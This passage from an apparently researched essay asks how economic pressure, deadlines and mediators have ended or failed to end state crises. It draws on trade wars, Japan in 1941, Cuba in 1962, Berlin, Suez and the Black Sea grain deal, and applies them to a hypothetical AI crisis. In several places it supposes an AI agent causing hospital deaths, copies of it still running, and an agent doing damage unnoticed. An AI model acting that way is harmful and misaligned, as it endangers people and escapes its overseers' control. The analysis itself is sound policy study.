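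| How did it end? | Two freezes, after 40 and 31 days | Tariffs began to come down after four years | Lifted after five months, main aim unmet |

The case with the most evenly shared pain took longest to end, while the oil embargo, in which one side profited, ended within months. How quickly the pain arrives and whether it reaches the people in charge seem to matter more than how evenly the two sides share it. Three famous cases chosen for their variety cannot establish this, but the mechanism would lead us to expect it, because a leader responds to pressure on himself and has no direct reason to care whether his rival is suffering equally. How evenly the pain is shared does affect the terms, because if only one side is hurting, that side makes the concessions.

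Chip controls would work too slowly to influence a government in the first few weeks of an AI crisis. A car factory uses up magnets and an economy burns oil every day, but a chip in a data centre keeps working for years after the seller stops shipping. Suppose Country B answered the hospital deaths by ending chip sales to Country A. Country A's AI companies would keep running the chips they had, and the loss would appear much later, in the models they could not train.

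Cutting off chips can quickly hurt a firm that builds them into its products. Fishman writes that when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased, and it survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. Rented computing power is also supplied continuously, so a government can order firms to switch it off in a day. The November 2026 rule on data centres therefore gives Washington a faster weapon than a ban on shipping chips. Using it might bring a crisis to a head sooner, but whether the other side would then settle or retaliate depends on what else it could do in the meantime.

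### Each round makes the next one cheaper

The first embargo is usually the most painful, because the target has not prepared for it. Suppose it costs the target 100 and that after each round the target replaces 30 per cent of what it still buys from its rival. Later rounds then cost 70, 49 and 34. If its leaders look for a settlement only when the cost exceeds 40, the first three embargoes push them towards one and the fourth does not. (These figures are invented.)

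How fast a country can replace a lost supply depends on the product. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China kept its masks at home, American shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. But a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start production, although Bessent has said the United States could break China's hold on the whole supply chain in two years. Bystanders also adapt. After Washington shut some Russian firms out of parts of the American financial system in 2014, China began building its own international payment network, which now links roughly 1,700 institutions. After the 1973 embargo, the main oil importers set up the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency stocks.

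*Hard Then, Harder Now* examines the longest-running example. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The list of banned goods kept growing, members asked for thousands of exemptions a year during the 1970s, and Soviet agents stole or bought much of what they wanted. The US Defense Department estimated that these thefts and purchases cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in the decade to the mid-1980s. The Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it got, and according to the study, this did more than the embargo to keep the Soviet Union behind.

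China is much better at using technology. After losing access to the most advanced chipmaking machines, the manufacturer SMIC used older ones to produce 5-nanometre chips, though it had to discard more of them than its Taiwanese rival did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, having trained it on fewer and weaker chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. That is hard to test because nobody knows how far Chinese firms would have got with unlimited Nvidia chips. Engineers who found ways to manage with fewer chips could have done even more with plenty.

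*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) forecasts that American chip controls will stay effective longer than China's rare-earth controls. When China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, prices rose about tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by finding other suppliers. A ban also raises costs for China's own magnet makers. Chips are harder to replace because the most advanced ones keep improving, and American and allied firms control roughly 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment. Smuggling probably supplied only 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity in 2024. Fishman also considers the American chokepoints stronger. The economist Adam Posen, whose view Fishman disputes, argued in 2025 that China could always retaliate with something worse, and that Washington should seek calm until it depended less on China.

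The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Camba asks which weapon would last longer if both sides used theirs to the full, while Posen was concerned with who would win the next round. In 2025 the quick weapon beat the durable one. If Camba is right, the United States will have less to fear from China over time, while China will still have much to fear from the United States, so Washington will have less reason to stop. If chip controls also lose their force, neither government will have much reason to stop. In either case, the economic pressure that froze the 2025 crisis will be weaker in a future one.

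Camba expects new mines and refineries to reduce China's advantage in rare earths by the early 2030s if they open on schedule, so Chinese limits on rare-earth exports could still work in an AI crisis before then. A government that is losing leverage has a reason to use it while it still works, but using it makes the other side look for substitutes faster.

### Fear of future losses

Cordell Hull, the secretary of state who championed the 1934 act, had believed since the First World War that free trade went with peace and trade barriers with war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that whether trade brings peace depends on how much trade a dependent state expects in the future. Dependence gives the state a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, but a reason to fight before it grows weaker if it expects a rival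 to cut it off.

Suppose trade is worth 100 a year to a state, and losing it would cost 80 because its factories are built around foreign supplies. If the state thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 82. If it thinks the chance is 30 per cent, the value is 30 − 56 = −26. Suppose it also thinks that a war to seize what it needs would be worth −10, after counting the dead and the risk of defeat. Then it prefers peace in the first case and war in the second, although its current trade is the same in both. It prefers war whenever it puts the chance of continued trade below about 39 per cent.

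Copeland applies this theory to Germany before 1914 and to Japan before it attacked the United States in 1941. Germany traded heavily with its future enemies, but its leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials. The theory explains why high trade did not prevent either war. But expectations are hard to observe, and they may result from hostility instead of causing it. A government planning a war will expect its enemies to cut off trade, and its enemies may do so because they see the war coming. Drezner's argument that states use sanctions most against rivals they already expect to fight raises the same difficulty.

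If Copeland is even partly right, the purpose of an embargo matters as much as its cost. Fishman distinguishes between holding economic weapons in reserve, to deter a rival from a specific act, and using them now, to weaken it whatever it does. The United States has mostly used chip restrictions to weaken its rival. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted the country to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A rival that faces the same restrictions however it behaves gains nothing from restraint and can expect its position to get worse every year.

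The Trump administration has wavered between this approach and selling China enough chips to keep it dependent. Copeland's theory would favour the sales only if Beijing expected them to last, and it has little reason to expect that when the two governments extend their truce by two months at a time. Farmers can plan a soybean shipment within two months, but a new chip industry takes many years to build, so Beijing has to decide whether to build one based on what it expects from Washington long after January 2027.

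## Do deadlines force a settlement or a war?

People who doubt that economic pain will stop a crisis often hope that a deadline will, because leaders tend to postpone hard choices until a date forces them to decide. Deadlines have preceded both settlement and war. In October 1962 Washington asked the Soviet Union for an answer by the next day, and the Soviet Union agreed in that time to take its missiles out of Cuba. In 1941 Japan's leaders set a series of deadlines that ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor.

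### Three kinds of time limit

An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a threatened penalty, like those the United States gave Iran in 2026. If the rival doesn't comply, the government that issued it has to carry out the threat or be seen to drop it.

A truce or suspension with an expiry date lapses unless the parties renew it, as Washington and Beijing did with their tariff truce in 2026. Renewing it is easier than dropping an ultimatum because nobody has to admit backing down.

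A government faces a private deadline when it is running out of something, such as oil, money to keep its reservists in uniform, or weeks of good weather for an invasion. Its rival may not know about the deadline, and may even have created it by accident.

In November 1941 Tokyo faced two deadlines. Its pact with Germany and others against international communism was about to expire, and the members simply agreed to renew it for five years and sign in Berlin on the 25th. Tokyo had also told its ambassador in Washington to reach an agreement with the Americans by the 25th. That deadline came from Tokyo's own undisclosed schedule, and Tokyo could extend it by only a few days.

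### Risk and reputation

Most governments would not start a nuclear war over a single island or sea lane, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling described a threat that might still work, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes a step that creates some risk of a war neither side wants, such as sending its warships close to its rival's, and lets the risk continue until the rival gives way. The brink was Schelling's central metaphor, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), although the word "brinkmanship" was already in use.

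Suppose that conceding would cost each government 10 and war would cost it 1,000. A threat of certain war is not credible, but a day with a 0.5 per cent chance of war has an expected cost of only 5. Holding out for one more day makes sense if the rival is more likely than not to give way by tomorrow. Both governments can believe that on the same day, and again on the next. After two weeks the chance of war has reached 6.8 per cent, and each government has run an expected loss of 68 to avoid conceding something worth 10. (These figures are invented.)

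Leaders in a crisis are hard to predict. McDermott, writing on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, stresses that they differ in risk tolerance, self-control and resilience, so neither side can be sure what the other's leader is thinking or feeling. Usually a person still has to choose whether to escalate, so the "chance" in Schelling's threat depends partly on that person's temper.

Leaders may also be afraid of looking weak at home. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political loss, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. These costs can help prevent a war, because a leader who was bluffing would not want to let them build up, so the rival learns who is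 serious. They can also make both leaders unwilling to back down. For example, if a leader would lose 20 by backing down at the start, 5 more for each day of public confrontation, and 60 by going to war, then after eight days the leader prefers war.

The main criticism is that this trap seems rare. Researchers who searched the crises since 1945 for audience costs found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them, and their publics cared more about the policy than about whether leaders kept their word. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* discusses experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz on what makes these costs larger. They rose if a leader backed down after fighting had begun, but Tomz found no evidence that a display of force beforehand raised them. If it does not, leaders cannot raise audience costs step by step before a war, as Fearon's model requires.

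*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates a model of repeated crises in which a country will accept a large penalty for backing down only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A truce that lapses every few months may therefore give a leader little reason to accept that penalty.

### Japan, 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and imported most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved to occupy the south of French Indochina, from where it could threaten the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July the United States and Britain froze Japanese assets, the Dutch colony did the same a day later, and in August the Americans cut off oil. Japan's leaders had thought the chance of a complete break in economic relations was at most 50 percent, according to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account on the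 ibiblio website.

The embargo had no time limit, but it put Japan's leaders under time pressure. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) told the emperor and ministers on 6 September that Japan was using up its oil day by day, and that by late 1942 American forces would be too strong to oppose. He said Japan should avoid any war it could, but warned that "wasting time now can prove disastrous". The same conference set a first deadline, and others followed.

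| Set on | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Early October, to decide on war if talks looked hopeless | The cabinet could not agree |
| 24 September | 15 October, demanded by the army and navy chiefs | The cabinet resigned on 16 October |
| Early November | 25 November, for a deal in Washington | Tokyo extended it |
| 22 November | 29 November | It passed, and Japan chose war on 1 December |

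The change of government in October gave Japan a real chance to stop. The emperor told the new prime minister, Hideki Tojo, to study the question again without being bound by the September decision, and the government revoked that decision. Tojo's ministers then spent a week on the alternatives, including waiting until March or giving up the idea of war.

The oil figures pushed them back towards war. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a companion account, records the estimate they received. If Japan went to war in December and captured the southern oilfields, its stock would fall from 8.4 million tons to 2.55 million after one year and 150,000 after two. At the rate of use those figures imply, 150,000 tons would last about eleven days. If Japan waited until March, its oil would run short by the middle of the second year. The armed forces also wanted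 most of the southern campaign finished by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north.

On 20 November Japan offered an interim deal in which it would move its troops out of southern Indochina if the Americans restored trade, supplied oil and stopped obstructing its efforts to make peace with China on Japanese terms. Secretary of State Cordell Hull took this last condition to mean ending American aid to China. Two days later he told the Japanese envoys that they could surely wait a few days, and that he was disappointed to be pressed for an answer while he was looking for a compromise. On 26 November, the day the Japanese carriers sailed for Hawaii, Hull rejected the offer and presented much tougher terms.

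American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages to its embassy in Washington. In a decoded cable of 11 November 1941, which ibiblio reproduces, Tokyo called the 25 November deadline "absolutely immovable". Eleven days later it allowed four more days and told its ambassadors that they could not guess the reasons for the hurry. Washington therefore knew there was a deadline but not exactly what would follow it. After the final deadline had passed, Tokyo kept the Americans from becoming suspicious by telling the press that the talks were continuing, according to a cable of 1 December that ibiblio also reproduces. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

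*Shift of Emphasis* puts too much weight on the October deadline when it blames the high command's insistence on that date for pushing Japan into war. In mid-October Tojo, then war minister, said that accepting the American demands over troops in China would solve the problem, but the army refused to accept them. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to change the terms. The embargo did make delay much more harmful to Japan, though. Its ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, had warned in September that Washington could achieve the objective of a war without bloodshed simply by continuing the economic pressure. In Tokyo, that looked like a reason to fight soon.

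### Cuba, 1962

President Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was building bases for nuclear missiles. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* explains that Kennedy called the measure a quarantine because other countries might see a "blockade" as an act of war. The quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October, which gave Moscow more than a day to decide what its ships should do. It had no end date, and Kennedy could have kept it up for weeks.

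The American naval blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and work on the bases continued. On 23 October Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that American forces would need seven days to prepare to invade. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

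Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Kennedy wanted an answer the next day but had called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, also denied giving an ultimatum, but wrote that he had told Dobrynin the United States would remove the bases if the Soviet Union didn't. The demand was an ultimatum in substance, because it had a deadline and a penalty. Avoiding the word was still useful, because Dobrynin had replied that his government would not accept ultimatums, and Moscow could now comply without appearing to obey one.

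The Soviet Union would publicly agree to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade, but Robert Kennedy also made a private offer. By Dobrynin's account, when he asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said the president saw no great difficulty in removing them within four or five months, provided nobody mentioned it in public, since NATO would resent an open trade. In his own memorandum, Kennedy insisted that there was no deal, and someone crossed out by hand the sentence about settling the matter in four or five months. Dobrynin reported that three days later Kennedy confirmed the understanding and again ruled out any public link to Cuba.

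The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the public terms on 28 October. His letter of 26 October had already suggested much the same bargain, so the deadline may have hurried the settlement rather than caused it. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the offer on Turkey a "hedged promise" and says the documents don't show what President Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

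Robert Kennedy had also warned Dobrynin that if American planes began returning fire, "a chain reaction will quickly start", and that some of the generals were eager for a fight. This was close to Schelling's threat, because it described a danger that neither leader wanted or fully controlled. It gave Khrushchev a reason to settle quickly.

Neither leader knew about another danger that evening, so it could not have influenced their decisions. Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries while American ships and planes were hunting it. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, published the recollections of Vasily Arkhipov, the senior officer who was on the submarine's tower with the captain, Valentin Savitsky. Arkhipov described searchlights, planes 20 to 30 metres overhead and more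 than 300 shells fired close to the submarine. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, Savitsky thought that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairs, he said, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed the captain.

It is uncertain how close this came to a launch. Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov's account never mentions the nuclear torpedo. In *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi 2002), the submarine's radio-intercept chief, Vadim Orlov, says Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die, then consulted two officers and decided to surface. The accounts disagree on the order of events. Even in the mildest version, the quarantine had put an exhausted crew with a nuclear weapon among hostile ships. A risk that leaders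 don't know about makes a confrontation more dangerous without putting any pressure on them to end it. An AI agent that does damage unnoticed during a crisis would create the same kind of risk.

### The Straits of Tiran, 1967

The Straits of Tiran connect the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aqaba and so to Eilat, Israel's southern port. Israel captured the Egyptian side of the straits in the war of 1956. When it withdrew the next year, it declared that it would treat armed interference with its ships there as an attack entitling it to defend itself. This warning set no deadline, but it specified in advance an act that would mean war.

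In May 1967 Egypt sent its army into Sinai, the desert on Israel's border, and told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. On 22 May its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that the Straits of Tiran were closed to Israeli ships. Most of Israel's trade went through its Mediterranean ports, although oil from Iran came through the straits to Eilat. The closure mattered less for trade than as a test of whether Israel had meant what it said.

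Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, visited Paris, London and Washington, where President Lyndon Johnson asked for time to organise an international fleet to escort ships through the straits. The Israeli cabinet agreed on 28 May to hold off on an attack. But few governments were willing to provide ships, and no fleet sailed. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

Meanwhile, Israel had called up most of its reserves, and it could not keep them mobilised for long because the call-up had taken so many people from farms, factories and bus depots. On 5 June, two weeks after Nasser's announcement, its air force destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the ground. Egypt's vice-president had been due in Washington for talks on 7 June.

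Audience costs seem to fit the 1967 crisis, since Egypt and Israel had both taken public positions that were hard to retreat from. Critics of the theory reply that Israel's leaders had strong reasons to fight apart from their earlier statements, above all the Egyptian army on the border and the fear that accepting the closure of the Straits of Tiran would invite more pressure. They also faced a less severe private deadline than Japan's leaders had in 1941. American intelligence expected Israel to win quickly whoever struck first, so waiting risked a bloodier war but probably not defeat.

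### What separated Cuba from the other two

In both 1941 and 1967, one government believed that if there had to be a war, it would do better to fight soon. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both worried about every extra day, but neither thought an early nuclear war would be better than a late one.

The Cuban missile crisis also allowed a private settlement, in which Kennedy could give Khrushchev a concession on Turkey without having to defend it in public. Japan had a private channel to Washington, but the two governments did not settle the issue of China through it. In 1967, war began two days before the scheduled date of a confidential meeting that might have produced a compromise.

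The ability to move a deadline seems to have mattered less. Japan let three deadlines pass and Israel postponed its decision, but both still went to war. Extra time helps only if it brings a new offer or changes how much harm another month of waiting will do. Partly resuming oil sales in the autumn of 1941 would have slowed the drain on Japan's reserves while the two sides talked. Hull was reluctant because it might also have helped Japan fight its war in China.

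These cases cannot show which difference was decisive, because the Cuban crisis had several advantages at once and was also the only one of the three in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have nuclear weapons in a crisis over AI between the United States and China, but that crisis would not necessarily have the other advantages.

### Settling at the last minute

There is good evidence outside international politics that deadlines produce deals. In one sample of court cases, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial. In bargaining experiments, volunteers who have to divide a sum of money within a time limit also often agree in the closing moments, under many different rules. This pattern is called the deadline effect. One explanation is that each side gains by waiting for the other to concede until waiting is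 no longer possible.

A deadline seems to affect the timing of a deal more than its content. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) varied the time pressure on bargainers and found that first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar regardless. That is consistent with the Cuban missile crisis, where the main terms were already circulating before Robert Kennedy asked for an answer.

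In bargaining experiments, the experimenter enforces the time limit, tells both players about it and pays them little or nothing if they fail to agree. Governments can hide or move their deadlines, and one government may see a failure to agree as an opportunity. In a well-known model of bargaining with secret deadlines, both sides wait, and the one whose time runs out first concedes everything. Japan's time ran out first in 1941, but it attacked, which the model doesn't allow. Other models predict more agreements when failure is worse for the bargainers. That prediction should apply best when war would be a disaster for both sides and both know it.

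Leaving a deal to the last minute is also more dangerous for states than for volunteers, who lose only a few dollars if they run out of time. A government needs time to get a message through, win over its cabinet and reach its forces, and an accident can happen in the meantime.

People also tend to allow too little time. *Ultimatum Deadlines* describes a game in which one player makes an offer and decides how long the other has to accept it. Players making offers tended to set deadlines that were too short, even for their own purposes. The paper concludes that someone unsure of the other side's situation should usually allow more time.

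In the hospital case, Country B might demand the agent's logs within 72 hours and threaten to cut off Country A's access to rented computing power. Country A might need longer than that to find out which logs exist. If it then missed the deadline, Country B could take the delay as a sign of guilt. A private request with a deadline that could be extended would serve Country B better, particularly if each extension depended on Country A handing over some of the evidence.

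But Country B would be under time pressure of its own. Its hospitals could not keep their networks disconnected for long, and if copies of the agent might still be running, each day of waiting could bring more deaths. Country A could ease that pressure by helping to find the copies and shut them down, even before anyone had settled who was to blame. The threatened cut-off would put Country A under time pressure too, because companies that depend on rented computing power would press their government to act before they went out of business.

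## When do mediators end a blockade, and when do they only postpone the fight?

Country B might well refuse Country A's help in searching for copies of the agent, because a rival's engineers could plant or steal things while they searched. A mediator, a third party that carries messages, proposes terms or guarantees a settlement, could run the search instead. Mediators helped end several of the crises that people compare with an AI crisis, although some later recurred.

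### What a mediator does

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) examines three approaches to mediation. Facilitation means carrying messages between governments that will not talk directly, as Pakistan, Qatar and Oman did between the United States and Iran in 2026. Formulation means drafting terms that both sides could accept. Manipulation, which does not imply trickery here, means offering rewards or threatening sanctions to change what the parties stand to gain or lose.

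A mediator can also lower the audience cost of backing down, discussed in the last section, because a leader who would look weak giving way to a rival may be able to give way to the United Nations. In 1962, the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American quarantine of Cuba and Kennedy to avoid a clash, and both agreed without conceding anything to each other. According to research summarised in *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019), arbitration may lower this cost further, because the leader can blame the arbitrator for the result.

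A mediator's last job is to check that both sides keep their promises. *Committing to Peace* (Walter 2017) found that negotiations to end civil wars almost always succeeded if a third party verified or enforced the settlement, and that the two sides almost always went back to fighting if none did. Walter blames a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Civil wars are an extreme case, because rebels usually have to disarm and then trust the government they were fighting, whereas two states that settle a dispute keep their armies.

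### Berlin, 1948–49

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. On 24 June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors, where about two million people lived. Most of Truman's advisers wanted to leave the city because they doubted that aircraft could feed and heat it.

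The first American flights, on 26 June, delivered 80 tons of supplies. The airlift grew, although sceptics had expected it to fail by winter. On Easter Sunday 1949 it brought in 13,000 tons, including 600 railway wagons' worth of coal, according to the US Air Force's *The Berlin Airlift*.

Neutral mediators tried first and failed. In October 1948 Juan Bramuglia, the Argentine foreign minister, spent two weeks shuttling between the delegations at the United Nations in Paris. Six members of the Security Council from outside the dispute then proposed that Moscow lift the blockade at once and that the four military governors begin, at the same time, arranging for the Soviet mark to become Berlin's only currency. The Western powers accepted, although this gave Moscow much of what it had demanded. According to Time's *Lesson for Juan*, the Soviet delegate asked for the currency change before the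 end of the blockade, and then vetoed the plan. A committee of neutral experts kept working on the currency question until 11 February 1949, when it reported that the four powers were too far apart for further work to be useful.

Four days later, the American diplomat Philip Jessup asked Yakov Malik, the Soviet representative at the UN, whether Stalin had deliberately left out the currency when he discussed lifting the blockade in an interview published on 30 January. Malik replied a month later that the omission was "not accidental". On 21 March he added that the Soviet Union would lift the blockade before the four foreign ministers met to discuss Germany, as long as they had set a date and the Western powers lifted their own restrictions on trade with the Soviet zone. Moscow had previously insisted that the ministers meet and reach agreement first, Time reported that spring.

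On 5 April Jessup read Malik a statement accepting this exchange and making clear that preparations for a West German state would continue. They met eight times. The four governments announced the result in early May, and traffic resumed on 12 May.

The airlift explains much of the difference between October and March. The US State Department's *Record of a Meeting in the Department of State* covers a 17 March discussion of how to answer Malik, in which Dean Rusk, then a senior official, observed that the blockade had been a handicap in negotiations until the airlift proved itself. By March the airlift had run through the winter and could continue indefinitely, so Moscow could no longer count on Berlin running out of food and coal. The Western counter-blockade was meanwhile causing severe shortages on the Soviet side. Washington also had financial reasons to settle. The meeting began with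 the American budget deficit, and Charles Bohlen, a specialist on the Soviet Union, raised the cost of the airlift as a reason to take Malik seriously.

Both sides were hurt, but one could hold out for longer. That fits the trade wars, where the side that was hurting more made more of the concessions. Why Stalin chose that moment can still only be inferred, because the relevant Moscow archives remain closed, as Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Blockaded Victors*.

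Strictly speaking, nobody mediated the deal that worked. Jessup and Malik represented the two main rivals, and the UN gave them a place to start talking without anyone having asked for talks, which suited both governments. In late April the State Department was still calling the conversations "purely exploratory", according to the news report *Will Russia Lift Berlin Blockade?* (Papers Past). Washington had refused to negotiate under pressure, but Jessup had worked out that it could explain its change of mind by saying that the pressure had failed, so it could now talk. The Soviet Union got its conference of foreign ministers, which opened in Paris on 23 May, the same day that the West German state Moscow had tried to prevent came into being.

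That settled the blockade, since neither side reimposed its restrictions, but the dispute continued. The agreement left the West's right to reach Berlin by land as vague as before, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, urged the Americans not to let the airlift run down. The airlift continued until the end of September to build up stocks. In November 1958 Khrushchev reopened the question by giving the Western powers six months to leave the city.

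### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, the shipping route between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. The UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, brought the British, French and Egyptian foreign ministers together in private and drafted six principles, among them free passage for all ships and respect for Egypt's sovereignty. The Security Council adopted them unanimously on 13 October. The drafting succeeded, but Britain, France and Israel had been planning an attack since the summer.

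Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. The next day Britain and France, presenting themselves as peacemakers, gave both sides 12 hours to stop fighting and pull back ten miles from the canal, and offered to station troops there to keep them apart. Israel's forces had not yet reached the canal, so Israel could accept without giving anything up. Egypt refused, and British and French aircraft began bombing it. A third party's offer to separate two enemies deserves suspicion if the third party helped to start the fight, as Britain and France had.

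The United States opposed its allies Britain and France, and after they vetoed its resolution in the Security Council, the General Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal by 64 votes to 5. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, abstained because the resolution provided for no steps towards a settlement once the shooting stopped. He proposed an international force to supervise the ceasefire, and on 4 November the Assembly gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to plan one. The plan excluded troops from the Security Council's five permanent members and required Egypt's consent. When the Assembly approved it on 7 November, Britain and France voted in favour, saying that this was the effective force they had been asking for. The force gave them a way to describe their retreat as a handover. UN Peacekeeping calls it a precondition for both the ceasefire and the withdrawal.

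Britain still did not leave. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) shows that financial pressure changed its position in the following month. Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80 and was spending its dollar reserves to hold it there. The Bank of England believed that if reserves fell below $2 billion, markets would expect a devaluation. Once the fighting began, the loss of reserves became a speculative attack. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, needed American help, and on 22 November he cabled the US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, that an economic disaster would be "a major victory for the communists". Humphrey replied that help would come when Britain was conforming to the United Nations instead of defying it.

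On 4 December Macmillan would have to announce that reserves had fallen sharply. On the 3rd the cabinet accepted a full withdrawal by 22 December, and Humphrey surprised the British officials in the room by proposing $561 million from the International Monetary Fund immediately and another $739 million on call. Macmillan had appealed for a month without success before the concession brought this $1.3 billion offer within a day.

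Hammarskjöld and Pearson depended on the parties' consent, while the United States could ruin Britain. American power determined when Britain would leave, and the UN force affected how the departure looked. A mediator can compel a party this way only if the party depends heavily on it and can't quickly find help elsewhere. Compulsion of this kind doesn't fully explain even this case. France and Israel also withdrew, although Boughton notes that speculative pressure was unimportant for them, since their currencies were not convertible.

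The UN force patrolled the Egyptian side of the border with Israel for over ten years. Its weakness was that it could stay only with Egypt's consent. When Egypt told it to leave in May 1967, U Thant agreed that Egypt had the right, and the war over the Straits of Tiran followed within three weeks. The force only postponed the fight, but a decade without war was worth having between two governments that had fought twice in eight years.

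### The Black Sea, 2022–23

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped merchant ships from using Ukraine's Black Sea ports. In July, Turkey and the UN arranged for grain ships to sail from three of them. Russia and Ukraine would not sign a document with each other, so each signed its own copy with Turkey and the UN. Turkey was well placed to mediate because it sold drones to Ukraine, stayed out of the Western sanctions on Russia, and controls the strait at Istanbul that every ship leaving the Black Sea must pass through.

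Teams of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials from a coordination centre in Istanbul inspected ships together for forbidden cargo. The scheme moved 32.8 million tons of food on 1,003 voyages in just under a year, according to the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). The food went to 45 countries. UN News' *Black Sea Grain Initiative extended on deadline day* (2023) credits the scheme with a fall of some 18 per cent in food prices. Other factors also pushed prices down in that period, so 18 per cent is probably an upper limit on the scheme's effect.

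The mediators kept the bargain alive while the war continued. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October 2022, after drones attacked its fleet, and returned four days later, saying that Ukraine had promised in writing, through the mediators, not to use the corridor for military purposes.

But the deal had to be renewed every few months. It ran for 120 days at first, and in November the parties renewed it for another 120. In March and May 2023 Russia would agree to only 60 days each time. Russia could also slow traffic without leaving the deal, because every party had to approve each ship. Inspections fell from a peak of 11 a day in October 2022 to fewer than five a day from April to June 2023, according to Aboissa's *Black Sea Initiative completes one year in search of renewal*. Monthly exports fell from 4.2 million tonnes in October to 1.3 million in May, partly because one of the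 three ports was excluded. No new ship received approval after 27 June, and by mid-July a single vessel was still loading in Odesa, with 29 applications waiting.

Russia withdrew on 17 July. The UN had promised in a separate memorandum to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets, and the Kremlin complained that its demands under that memorandum had not been met. The UN could lobby the banks, insurers and Western governments whose decisions were holding up Russian trade, but it had no power over them and no money of its own to offer. In August Ukraine opened its own route along the western coast, using missiles and sea drones to keep Russian warships at a distance, and its exports recovered over the following months. As in Berlin, the side under blockade did best once it could get around the blockade by itself.

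### Do mediated settlements last?

The International Crisis Behavior Project's data support mediation fairly well in the short run. *Mediating international crises*, by Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, found that mediated crises were more likely than others to end in compromise and formal agreement, and that tension tended to fall in the longer term after mediation.

Comparing mediated and unmediated crises can mislead because mediators choose their cases, and Wilkenfeld and Quinn report that they tend to take on the hardest ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of easy crises and 20 per cent of hard ones end in agreement without help, and that a mediator adds 20 points to either rate. If mediators go only to the hard crises, 40 per cent of mediated crises will end in agreement, compared with 60 per cent of unmediated ones. Mediation will look harmful even though it doubled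 the success rate in the crises where it was tried. Since recorded outcomes are better for mediated crises despite this bias, the true benefit of mediation may be larger than the recorded one.

Wilkenfeld and Quinn's preliminary estimates for crises between 1990 and 2015 put the chance of mediation at 69 per cent when at least one side acted through proxies, such as a militia it armed, and 35 per cent without proxies. But the chance of a formal agreement was only 13 per cent with proxies, against 35 per cent without them. Proxies have narrow aims of their own, which makes it hard to find terms that suit everyone. Mediators' record also seems to depend on the period. Over the century from 1918, they were more often effective at reducing violence in long-running rivalries than in other crises, but that advantage disappears after the Cold War.

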